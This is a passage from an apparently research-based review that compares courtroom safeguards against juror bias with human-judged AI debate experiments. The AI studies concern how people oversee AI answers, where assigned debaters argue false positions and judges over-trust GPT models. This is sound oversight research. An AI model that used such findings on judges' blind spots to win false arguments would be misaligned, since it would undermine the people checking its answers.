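Michael Finkelstein and Bruce Levin later confirmed that lawyers were mostly guessing. They studied 16 federal trials in New York in which both sides submitted their challenges at the same time, and found that the two sides struck the same person surprisingly often. That should rarely happen if lawyers can tell whom a juror favours. In the most common system, lawyers also don't know who will replace a juror they strike. In a story Ford retells, a lawyer in a malpractice case against a cardiologist struck a nurse and got a physician's husband, then struck the husband and got a cardiology student. By then the lawyer had no challenges left and would have preferred the nurse.

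Better data and software might help lawyers choose which jurors to challenge. Ford asked what would happen if lawyers knew everything about each juror, and concluded that the juries would still probably be worse than randomly selected ones. Perfect challenges leave the people closest to the middle of the pool, and the middle isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose 24 of 32 potential jurors would each convict with a probability of 70%, and the other eight with a probability of 10%. The average across the pool is 55%. Each side has ten challenges. The prosecutor strikes all eight lenient jurors and two others, the defence lawyer strikes ten of the rest, and the remaining twelve would each convict with a probability of 70%. The average rises by 15 points, even though neither lawyer made a mistake, because the challenges removed everyone with the minority view.

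Challenges can also favour the more skilful side. Lehmann and Smith (2013) illustrate this in *Power to Bias?* with a simple model. Half the potential jurors visibly lean towards the defence and half towards the prosecution, and each side tries to remove everyone who leans the other way. If both sides succeed half the time, a seated juror is equally likely to lean either way. But if the defence succeeds 70% of the time and the prosecution only 50%, the chance that a seated juror leans towards the defence rises to 62.5%.

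They then tested the model on felony trials in four large American counties. Where trial judges gave lawyers more freedom in voir dire, the jurors who served leaned more towards the defence before deliberating. Nearly all of this effect came from trials in which the defence lawyer was more skilled than the prosecutor. The racial make-up of the juries barely changed, so anyone who checked only the jurors' visible characteristics would have missed the shift.

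*Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), a study of 277 civil trials, reports that lawyers' challenges were related to jurors' race and ethnicity, but that the two sides' challenges cancelled out. Challenges by evenly matched sides may therefore have little effect on average, good or bad, and a random draw would be cheaper. Jury size had a substantial effect on how many jurors came from minorities, and the study recommends returning to juries of twelve.

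### When the screening rule has a leaning

In American death penalty cases, courts remove potential jurors whose opposition to the penalty would substantially impair their ability to apply the law. This is called *death qualification*. Courts do this because the jury may have to choose the sentence. But the same jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty, and Ellsworth's research showed that opponents of the death penalty are less likely to convict. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court allowed the practice even while assuming that it makes juries somewhat more inclined to convict.

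Death qualification may have only a modest effect on the average juror. About one in seven of Ellsworth's 216 deliberating mock jurors would never have imposed the death penalty. If such people vote to convict 40% of the time in a close case and everyone else does so 60% of the time, removing them raises the average rate from 57% to 60%. The effect on the makeup of individual juries is much larger. Roughly five in six randomly chosen juries of twelve would include at least one of these people, and death qualification removes them all. Those juries lose a member who was more likely than the others to speak up for the defence.

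A similar problem could arise with debate judges. A developer might exclude people who distrust health agencies, on the reasonable grounds that they won't accept official statistics as evidence. The remaining judges would handle statistics better but would be less likely to notice when an agency had made a mistake.

### Telling jurors to ignore what they know

When jurors hear evidence the law doesn't allow them to consider, the trial judge normally tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction to disregard it did not reliably remove that effect.

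Telling jurors to disregard evidence can even backfire. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes an experiment from the 1950s in which mock jurors learned that a defendant had insurance. Jurors whom the judge told to ignore the insurance awarded more money than those who heard about it without objection. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that trying not to think about something while following a complicated trial makes it more prominent in a juror's mind. The other, *reactance*, is that people resist restrictions on their freedom to decide.

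Locatelli varied the strength of the instruction in the experiment on newspaper stories about an assault case. Some participants received standard jury instructions, some also received a specific order to ignore the publicity, and some received that order with a warning that publicity can be unreliable. The strongest version increased guilt ratings and guilty verdicts among people who had read about a confession. Stronger instructions weakened the combined effect of the article and participants' own attitudes among people who had read about a criminal record. It would have been hard to predict which kind of information the instructions would help with and which they would make worse.

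McCowan wrote new jury instructions inspired by moral foundations theory, which explains moral disagreement by differences in the values people find most important. In two experiments with 544 and 509 participants, these instructions also mostly failed to help jurors disregard prejudicial evidence.

### Giving jurors a reason to doubt it

Jurors seem more willing to ignore information when they have a reason to think it is misleading. Sandberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors learned that a wiretap recording was inadmissible, either because the police had obtained it illegally or because it was unreliable. More jurors convicted when the recording was illegal than when it was unreliable.

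We would expect this from people trying to get the right answer. An illegal recording of a confession is still very good evidence of guilt, while an unreliable recording is weak evidence even if the police obtained it legally. In terms of Bayes' rule, only unreliability lowers the likelihood ratio.

Steven Fein and colleagues similarly made mock jurors suspicious of why they were being given incriminating information. In one study, jurors read an article in which the defence lawyer questioned why the press was printing it. In another, the defence lawyer objected to some testimony and questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing it. In both studies, these jurors convicted at rates similar to those of jurors who had never come across the information. This is one of the few results in which a safeguard removed the bias almost completely.

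Sandberg and colleagues tried to build on these findings. Their participants read about a bar shooting in which the defendant claimed self-defence, and learned about an old conviction that the jury should not have heard about. The researchers tested four additions to the usual instruction:

- the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak
- the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant
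- jurors committed themselves at the start to disregarding inadmissible evidence
- jurors gave advice to future jurors on how to disregard it

In the first study, with 322 participants, none of the four additions had a significant effect alone. Only the combination of all four did. The estimated chance of a "not guilty" vote was 48% with none of them and 60% with all four. This result is weaker than it looks because a design with four additions tests fifteen effects and interactions. If none were real, the chance of at least one appearing significant would be about 54%.

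A second study with 624 participants compared the full package with the usual instruction, with no objection, and with a trial in which the conviction never came up. The four groups did not differ significantly overall. The package was significantly better than the usual instruction only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction.

A more serious problem is that hearing about the old conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts in this study, so the package had no measurable bias to correct. Jurors who received the package convicted slightly less often than jurors who had never heard about the conviction. If anything, the package may have made jurors more lenient, as rehabilitation did for Crocker and Kovera's jurors.

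Suspicion is therefore promising but unproven as a general remedy. In an AI debate, an honest debater might explain why a popular belief comes from an unreliable source, but a dishonest one could cast the same doubt on a good source. Fein's experiments did not test whether jurors can tell when suspicion is warranted.

### Warning jurors about implicit bias

Many American courts now show jurors a short video about implicit bias (automatic associations that can influence judgement without conscious intent), or have the trial judge explain it. *White Participants' Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* (Lawrence, Gittings and colleagues, 2025) reviews the few tests of these measures. Most involved criminal trials with Black or white defendants and found no bias against the Black defendants to begin with, so they could not show that the measures reduce it.

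The same research group therefore ran a mock civil trial with a Black or white plaintiff and only white jurors. This time, jurors with stronger racial biases gave the Black plaintiff less favourable verdicts. Neither the video nor the judge's explanation weakened this link between bias and verdicts, but the judge's explanation made jurors 1.65 times as likely to find for the Black plaintiff. The video did not change that likelihood.

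The explanation moved the average without narrowing the gap between more and less biased jurors. That shift could still be useful if the average was wrong to begin with. But participants may have shifted because they guessed what the researchers wanted, which Lawrence and colleagues say they can't rule out. In one other experiment, a video did not reduce the bias from pretrial publicity.

*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies with 7,397 participants that found a small racial bias. The bias was stronger in studies where jurors received no judicial instructions. This suggests that instructions may reduce bias, although studies with and without them probably differed in other ways too.

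Lawrence and colleagues report that instructions have little or no debiasing effect even when jurors hear them before the trial. For example, jurors told not to hold silence against a defendant still find it hard not to. Even the most basic instruction may have side effects. Young, Levinson and Sinnett (2014), in *Innocent until Primed*, seated people in a real jury box and showed them a video of a federal judge explaining the presumption of innocence. They present evidence that the explanation acts as a racial cue, drawing attention to Black faces. The task measured attention, not verdicts, so it is unclear whether this would affect a trial.

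Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 1,016 white participants and found that most liked the idea of these warnings. The warnings' popularity makes them easy to adopt, but it could also lead courts to believe they have dealt with the problem.

### Delay, distance and clearer evidence

If a case has attracted a lot of publicity, the court can postpone the trial in the hope that people will forget the coverage. Locatelli points out that the coverage may resume when the trial starts, and that people may forget emotional stories less easily than factual ones. The meta-analysis of pretrial publicity discussed earlier also linked longer delays to larger effects. That comparison was between studies, so it doesn't prove that waiting increases the effect of publicity, but it gives no reason to think that waiting reduces it.

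Moving the trial, or bringing in jurors from elsewhere, makes more sense because it replaces the people who saw the news instead of trying to undo its effect on them. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. When researchers randomly choose who reads damaging news, the people who don't read it don't show the bias. Courts seldom use this remedy because it is expensive and local people often want the trial held where the crime took place. According to Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it*, publicity in death penalty cases tends to be highly negative and sensational, and courts rarely move even those trials.

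Moving a trial also brings in jurors with different leanings. Locatelli recounts how the trial of the police officers accused of assaulting Rodney King was moved to a mostly white community, where the jury acquitted them, and critics blamed the move. A move also doesn't help if everyone in the country has seen the news. In AI debate, the equivalent of a new location is to find judges who have never thought about the question, as Michael and colleagues did by using obscure fiction. That doesn't work for topics like vaccines or climate change, which judges will already have thought about.

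Making the evidence clearer might help more widely. The interviews with Indianapolis jurors suggested that irrelevant influences matter much less when the evidence is strong. Bastian's *Review of Prior Research Identifies Three Main Sources of Bias* reports several proposals for improving expert testimony, such as training experts to explain themselves to lay people and making them independent of both sides. Another is *linear sequential unmasking*, in which a forensic examiner must analyse a fingerprint from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's, and can revise that analysis only within limits afterwards. These ideas are sensible, but they are only proposals. The Indianapolis data compare different trials, so they don't show the effect of presenting the same evidence more clearly.

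### Letting jurors talk it over

Courts have long hoped that deliberation will cancel out individual biases. In 1996, Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer compared bias in individuals and groups and argued that a group can be more or less biased than its members, depending on how strong the individual bias is, how large the group is, how it reaches its decision and how close the case is.

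A simple calculation shows why closeness matters so much. It applies the earlier figures for supporters and opponents of the death penalty to two hypothetical juries of twelve, one made up entirely of supporters and the other entirely of opponents. The assumptions are that each juror's first vote is independent, that the majority on the first ballot always wins, and that ties are equally likely to go either way.

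| | Supporters who would convict | Opponents who would convict | All-supporter juries that convict | All-opponent juries that convict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close case | 60% | 40% | 75% | 25% |
| Strong case | 88% | 72% | 99.9% | 94% |

In the close case, a gap of 20 points between individuals becomes a gap of 50 points between juries. In the strong case, a gap of 16 points shrinks to about six. Group decisions thus reduce a bias when it is too small to change the majority and magnify it when it is large enough to do so. Both effects come from counting votes alone, since the calculation assumes that jurors don't persuade each other.

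If the jury in the close case had six supporters and six opponents, their leanings would cancel out and the jury would convict half the time. But that depends on a jury pool with roughly equal numbers of each. As Bastian notes, a jury can average out a belief that Black people commit more crimes only if an equal and opposite belief is just as common.

Discussion can add to the effect of vote-counting. *Making better decisions in groups* reviews research on *group polarization*, the tendency of groups to end up with a stronger version of what most members already thought. Jurors have moved towards harsher or more lenient verdicts after deliberating, and panels of professional judges have also gone further than their members' initial preferences suggested. Some of this may be reasonable, because if you lean slightly towards a view and then hear several new arguments for it, you probably should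 become more confident. But a group that leans one way mainly produces arguments for that side.

Christine Ruva and Anthony Coy tested what happens when people exposed to different publicity deliberate together. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* describes their 2020 experiment with 495 students in 96 juries of four to six people. The students watched a 21-minute video of a real trial, in which a babysitter was accused of killing a nine-month-old boy. A week earlier, some had read stories that were damaging to the babysitter, some had read stories that undermined the prosecution by casting suspicion on the boy's parents, and the rest had read irrelevant crime stories. Everyone on a "pure" jury had read the same kind of story, while "mixed" juries were split about evenly between two kinds.

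Before deliberation, both kinds of publicity had biased jurors' verdicts in the expected direction. What happened next depended on which stories they had read.

Deliberation made jurors more biased if everyone on the jury had read the stories against the prosecution. According to the University of South Florida, these juries returned "not guilty" verdicts every time. On mixed juries, the jurors who had read the stories remained less biased, but they passed some of their bias on to jurors who had read nothing about the case.

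Jurors who had read the stories against the babysitter became more lenient after deliberating, whoever they sat with, and their verdicts were then similar to those of jurors who had read nothing relevant. Only 38% of the pure juries in this group convicted. Ruva and Coy think that discussion reminded jurors of the presumption of innocence and the need for proof beyond reasonable doubt, which helps the defence in any doubtful case. But on pure juries, deliberation also made these jurors' views of the babysitter's and the parents' credibility more biased.

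This result raises doubts about using deliberation in AI debate. The publicity against the babysitter stopped affecting verdicts, apparently because criminal trials have a rule about who wins when there is doubt. Most debates between two answers have no such rule, so the effect of the stories against the prosecution may better predict what deliberation would do there. The bias from those stories grew among people who shared it and spread to people who didn't. It may have spread so easily because the stories also gave another account of who killed the child.

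The experiment was limited because its jurors were students, three-quarters of them women, who had only 25 minutes to deliberate. There were only about 16 juries for each of the six combinations of jurors, so the percentages are rough. However, an earlier study, which Palo Alto University also summarises, likewise found that mixed juries could reach less biased decisions and that bias spread to jurors who had not seen the publicity. In that study, talking to people with different biases did little to correct a juror's misreading of the evidence or mistaken memories.

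Deliberation can even bring out leanings that had no visible effect on verdicts before. *Juror characteristics on trial* studied a mock trial for rape by an intimate partner. Jurors' empathy, and whether they had experienced sexual victimisation, were related to their verdicts only after the group discussion.

### How the safeguards compare

Lawyers and courts often trust these safeguards far more than the evidence warrants. The American Society of Trial Consultants credits peremptory challenges with preserving "actual juror impartiality", although lawyers in Chicago did little better than chance when using them. Sandberg and colleagues list appeals in six states in 2023 alone that failed because courts presumed jurors had obeyed instructions to disregard something. Kerr observed in 1994 that many trial judges and lawyers thought publicity rarely affected verdicts, a belief based mostly on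 personal experience and anecdote. Such experience is a poor guide because a trial judge never finds out how the same jury would have voted without the publicity.

In the table, "supported" means there is good evidence for the specific benefit described. None of these safeguards has a strong record of making real verdicts more accurate.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main finding | Do courts trust it too much? |
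|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed questions about relevant attitudes | Supported, for finding leanings | Most answers predicted verdicts in three civil cases | No, many courts ask too little |
| Excluding people who saw the publicity, or moving the trial | Supported, mostly indirectly | People who don't see the publicity don't show its effect | No, courts rarely move trials |
| Suspicion about the source, or a reason to doubt it | Mixed | Worked well in early experiments, weakly in a later one | No, not standard practice |
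| Deliberation | Mixed | Shrinks some biases, magnifies and spreads others | Yes |
| Judge's explanation of implicit bias | Mixed | Better outcomes for Black plaintiffs, but racial attitudes mattered as much as before | Probably |
| Clearer expert evidence | Mixed, little direct testing | Leanings matter less in trials with strong evidence | Unclear |
| Asking jurors if they can be fair | Unsupported | Answers did not track bias | Yes |
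| Rehabilitation | Unsupported | Jurors felt less biased but were not | Yes |
| Peremptory challenges | Unsupported | Little average effect, large swings, advantage to the more skilled side | Yes |
| Orders to disregard | Unsupported | Often fail and sometimes backfire | Yes |
| Implicit-bias videos | Unsupported | No measurable reduction in bias | Probably |
| Delay | Unsupported | Publicity had larger effects after longer gaps | Unclear |
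| Death qualification | Tilts the jury | Removes people who are less likely to convict | Yes, if the aim is a neutral jury |

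## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

Researchers can test whether debate brings people with opposite leanings closer together more easily than they can test whether courtroom safeguards do, because in debate experiments they can choose questions with known answers and record each judge's beliefs beforehand. Three recent studies did this with human judges. The judges in one study had opinions about COVID-19, those in another had vague beliefs about little-known technology, and those in the third knew that the AI was usually right.

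### People with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and chose 34 with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Sceptics were those who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The researchers took the claims for debate from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. They kept 121, looking for claims where the wrong answer sounded plausible and people's beliefs might sway their judgement, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital.

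Each judge marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. The researchers supplied both sound and misleading web pages for the debaters to cite, so the debater with the false answer also had something to quote. The judges had to rely on what the debaters told them about these pages. In the consultancy sessions, GPT-4o was the consultant.

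Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. The gain from debate is modest, but it can't come from judges guessing again, because that would have pulled their accuracy towards 50%.

The study's abstract reports an improvement of up to 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs. This is the difference between their accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, from 64.2%. Most of the remaining gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

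Sceptical judges gained just as much from debate, going from 62.0% to 69.0%. Consultancy also helped them, so debate's advantage over it was only 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The study is therefore not evidence that debate works better on people with mainstream views. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change, and they reported an overall advantage for debate over consultancy of 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The advantage was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was presumably closer to 4 on climate claims.

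The reversals show where the advantage came from. These counts follow from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues report for COVID-19 claims:

| Sessions | Right at first, wrong afterwards | Wrong at first, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 23 of 134 (17%) | 38 of 82 (46%) |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |
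| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 33 of 131 (25%) | 44 of 90 (49%) |

Debate and consultancy each corrected a little under half of the people who started out wrong. Debate did better overall because it led far fewer people to abandon a right answer.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges switched from their first answer in 60% of sessions when the consultant argued against it, compared with 14% when the consultant agreed. This conflicts with their suggestion that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer gave it up in 46 of 76 sessions when the consultant argued for the wrong one. These judges were too easily persuaded when they heard only one side, and hearing an opponent as well seems to have protected them.

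The comparison between debate and consultancy has a weakness. All 68 participants did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They knew no more about the claims, since accuracy before the sessions was nearly the same, but they may have been better at weighing what they heard, which could explain some of debate's 10-point advantage. The before-and-after gain of 6.9 points doesn't depend on the comparison, although it also comes from a group selected for being thoughtful.

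### Confident judges barely gained

A study of priors should look hardest at the people with the strongest ones. Rahman and colleagues divided the sessions by how confident the judge was at the start: low (up to 40), moderate (40 to 70) or strong (above 70). Their percentages imply these results for debate:

| Confidence at the start | Debates | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
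|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 57% | 77% | 16 of 26 (62%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Moderate | 159 | 56% | 67% | 35 of 70 (50%) | 18 of 89 (20%) |
| Strong | 229 | 70% | 71% | 23 of 69 (33%) | 21 of 160 (13%) |

Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from judges who were unsure at the start. In just over half of the debates, the judge began with strong confidence, and accuracy in those debates rose by less than one point.

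Confident judges did not necessarily ignore the arguments. Those who were initially wrong changed their answers two and a half times as often as those who were initially right. But many more were initially right, so about as many switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Their confidence was also partly justified, since their initial accuracy was 70%, compared with about 56% for the other judges.

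Judges would show this general pattern if they followed Bayes' rule or if they discounted unwelcome arguments, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the practical problem for someone running debates is that judges who were confidently wrong still chose the wrong answer after the debate two times out of three.

Consultancy corrected 42% of the judges who were confidently wrong, compared with 33% for debate, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. It also misled twice as many of the judges who were confidently right as debate did.

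Judges' confidence became more realistic after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Judges' average score improved from 0.272 before debate, slightly worse than always saying 50%, to 0.231 afterwards. With consultancy, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Even after debate, judges who claimed more than 80% confidence were right less often than they claimed.

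The study says little about general leanings, since the two groups started out about equally accurate and left no gap for debate to close.

### Ten topics that few people know about

Carro and colleagues could test general leanings better, because their specific questions followed from general beliefs. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people have heard little about, including exoplanets, 3D-printed organs, images of black holes, controlled nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote a true general statement, such as that scientists have confirmed planets around other stars, and a false one, such as that these planets remain speculative. They then wrote ten matching pairs of specific statements for each topic.

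The researchers classified participants, also from Prolific, as grounded or erroneous judges based on which of the general statements they chose. Each participant then answered a specific question before and after a single debate, so nothing they learned from one debate could affect their verdict on another. When a sample had too many grounded or too many erroneous judges, the researchers removed some at random. General and specific beliefs were loosely linked, with about two-thirds of participants choosing the specific statement that matched their general one.

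The debaters had to argue consistently with the general statements too. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the debater with the true answer pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that a government can't ban an aircraft that doesn't really exist. This rule stopped the debaters from drifting towards the same position, which AI models trained to be truthful might otherwise do. It also made one of them defend a claim that many people could recognise as false once reminded of the facts, when a subtler lie might have been more convincing.

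In the main debate sample, 92 judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant rise. In the consultancy sample, 80 judges went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The consultancy judges were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Of the 41 who began with the right answer, 18 abandoned it, and of the 39 who began with the wrong answer, 16 corrected it. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than after debate.

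### How much of the rise was guesswork?

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% looks impressive partly because the judges started below 50%. If all 92 judges had forgotten their first answer and guessed between the two options, they would have learned nothing, but their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. That increase would be more than half of the reported gain.

Only 23 of the 92 judges changed their answers, 19 from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. Since 54 judges began with the wrong answer, if 23 judges chosen at random had switched, about 13 or 14 would have gone from wrong to right and nine or ten from right to wrong, raising accuracy by about four points. Random switching would produce a split as favourable as the actual one less than 1% of the time, so something in the debates was steering judges towards the truth.

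The size of the gain is less certain. A group that started at 50% accuracy and switched answers at the same rates would have gained about 12 points. The final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is also not clearly better than chance, or than the 48.8% after consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large between groups of these sizes would still arise about one time in four.

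Carro and colleagues ran two other experiments that their headline result doesn't include. In both, people read the same kind of debate and gave a new answer on their own before discussing it with anyone. These samples started close to 50%, which suggests that the low start in the main sample was due to chance. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was statistically significant alone.

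Across the three samples, the share of the 324 judges who were correct rose from 48% to 59%. Fifty-eight judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 did the reverse, a difference much too large to be luck. The final 59% is also clearly better than chance. The combined gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate than 16, and it is a little larger than the gain in the COVID-19 study, perhaps because these judges knew less to begin with.

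### Whether the gap closed

The combined samples also show what happened to the two kinds of judge:

| Judges | Number | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right judges misled | Wrong judges corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 181 | 65% | 70% | 14 of 117 (12%) | 24 of 64 (38%) |
| Erroneous | 143 | 28% | 44% | 11 of 40 (28%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |

Grounded judges were more accurate than erroneous ones by 37 percentage points before the debates and by 26 points afterwards. Debate thus reduced the influence of prior beliefs, which most courtroom safeguards failed to do, but it did not eliminate that influence, and the erroneous judges were still wrong more often than right.

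Carro and colleagues report that debate helped erroneous judges more than grounded ones, but they caution that part of this difference may reflect the erroneous judges' greater room to improve, and that no change within either group was significant after correction for multiple tests. The reversal rates are a stronger reason for caution. Grounded judges who started out wrong changed their answers three times as often as those who started out right, as expected if the arguments were guiding them. Among erroneous judges, the two rates were nearly the same. Because that group started at 28% accuracy, switching at nearly equal rates would raise its accuracy even if the arguments had no influence.

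These judges may have been guessing, or their general belief may have led some of them to the wrong answer. An erroneous judge who starts with the right specific answer holds two conflicting views. For example, someone might think that no exoplanet has been confirmed and still guess correctly that a space telescope found one. The debate makes the conflict obvious, and the judge can resolve it by giving up the correct answer. The general belief would then be misleading the judge during the debate itself. Only 40 erroneous judges started out right, and seven of the 11 who were misled came from one sample, so it's unclear from these data which explanation is right.

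The total gain across all judges is solid, but guesswork could explain the part that came from correcting people with a false general belief. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone relying on debate to correct false beliefs.

### Does the correction carry over to related questions?

A judge who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners really flew should also do better on other questions about them. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. On supersonic airliners, for example, someone who had read a debate about American policy in the 1970s might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight.

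Judges' accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to the related question, since 58.4% is close to the 57.6% accuracy of judges who answered the question they had seen debated. But the difference between those two figures could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, and 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, so the result is compatible with either complete carry-over or none.

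If it does carry over, that matters for rewards, because a developer could hope that a few debates on a topic would improve a judge's later verdicts on it. The erroneous judges' accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, while the grounded judges' accuracy fell slightly, from 73% to 71%. The questions before and after were different, so these figures compare two levels of accuracy and don't show individual people changing their minds.

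### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A developer could use only the verdicts in which the judge was confident after the debate. Carro and colleagues tested this on the main sample and one of the others. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85.

The stricter filter kept only 27.6% of verdicts, or about 60, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 84%. Still, accuracy rose steadily as the threshold rose, so confidence after a debate does seem to indicate something about whether the verdict is correct. With this filter, a developer would need to run nearly four debates to get one usable verdict.

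Filtering verdicts by confidence may also do little to reduce the influence of prior beliefs. In the main sample, erroneous judges, who began with a false belief, were right only 44% of the time, compared with 70% for grounded judges. Yet they reported slightly higher confidence after the debate, averaging 70 against 66. The filter would therefore keep many of their verdicts, and could even favour those verdicts on a topic where most judges share the false belief.

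High confidence *before* the debate might be a more useful warning. In Carro and colleagues' data, judges who began with low confidence gained about four points more than those who began with high confidence. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the much larger one among the COVID-19 judges. A verdict may deserve more trust if the judge started out unsure and became sure than if the judge was sure all along, though neither study tested such a rule.

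### When the prior is trust in the AI

The judges in those experiments had no reason to favour either debater. People who supervise a real AI system will usually know or be able to guess which answer it would choose, and they will know that the system is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues studied how that knowledge affects their judgement.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks. They gave a probability for each of two answers, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and gave new probabilities. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half of the participants also read two short arguments before the conversation, in which GPT-3.5 defended each answer in turn. These arguments formed a very small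 debate, with one statement per side and no replies.

Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from about 56% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by accepting its answer every time. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues report that people who had not seen the two arguments scored 69%, significantly below the AI. Those who had seen them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the AI's score.

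The planned comparisons found no overall benefit from reading both arguments. A later, unplanned analysis found that, on questions the AI had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not. On the other questions, they were not measurably less accurate. The benefit appeared on the questions where an overseer is needed, but the finding is tentative. A planned test of whether the arguments helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, measured by how far their probabilities moved, found no evidence that they did.

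On average, people who only talked to the AI multiplied their odds on its answer by about five, while those who had read both arguments multiplied them by about three. Reading a decent case for the other answer seems to have made people less trusting in general, which may be how the arguments helped. Being less trusting helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right. The probabilities given by people who had read both arguments were less well calibrated, as measured by the Brier score. However, when an AI is right three times in four, people who trust it more will look better calibrated even if they haven't checked anything.

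People resisted wrong answers to some extent. They multiplied their odds on the AI's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. But each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and only 72 of them got it right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, the person noticed the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. The rest were due to slips, luck or knowledge from elsewhere. Looking for contradictions was a sensible method against GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, but a more capable AI would contradict itself less often.

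### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Participants in that experiment couldn't look anything up and spent only about seven minutes on each question. So for their main study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

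This study is a good test of how evidence affects people's trust in an AI, although it contained no debate. The freelancers scored 74% without the list and 73% with it, about the same as GPT-4. After doing their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Paying the later participants a $15 bonus for every correct answer didn't prevent this.

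In this experiment, people grew more confident in false answers as they saw more evidence. A judge who reads evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in a false answer, because evidence tends to favour the truth. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and suggest that people grew more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong answer to a legal question can contain a dozen true statements and one false step, so someone who checks the statements one by one will find that most are true. However, the experiment included only 12 questions with wrong answers, and on some of them the evidence a layperson could find may have been misleading.

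In the group without the list, people's scores had a standard deviation of four points. It would have been about six if each person had independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right. The scores were probably this similar because people had mostly adopted the same answers from GPT-4.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have raised the scores of weak judges and lowered those of strong ones, but ten people are too few for firm conclusions.

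Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, which had found that people talking to an AI outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they hardly talked to the AI. Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, so it will stop working as AI systems improve. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since people may also have talked longer about the questions they found hardest.

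Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tried, which didn't include a debate with several rounds and rebuttals. But their results show that judges can keep trusting the AI even when they have internet access, 20 minutes per question and a cash incentive. A debate that revealed which answer the AI preferred would therefore have to overcome a prior that is hard to change.

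### Override, and who was prone to it

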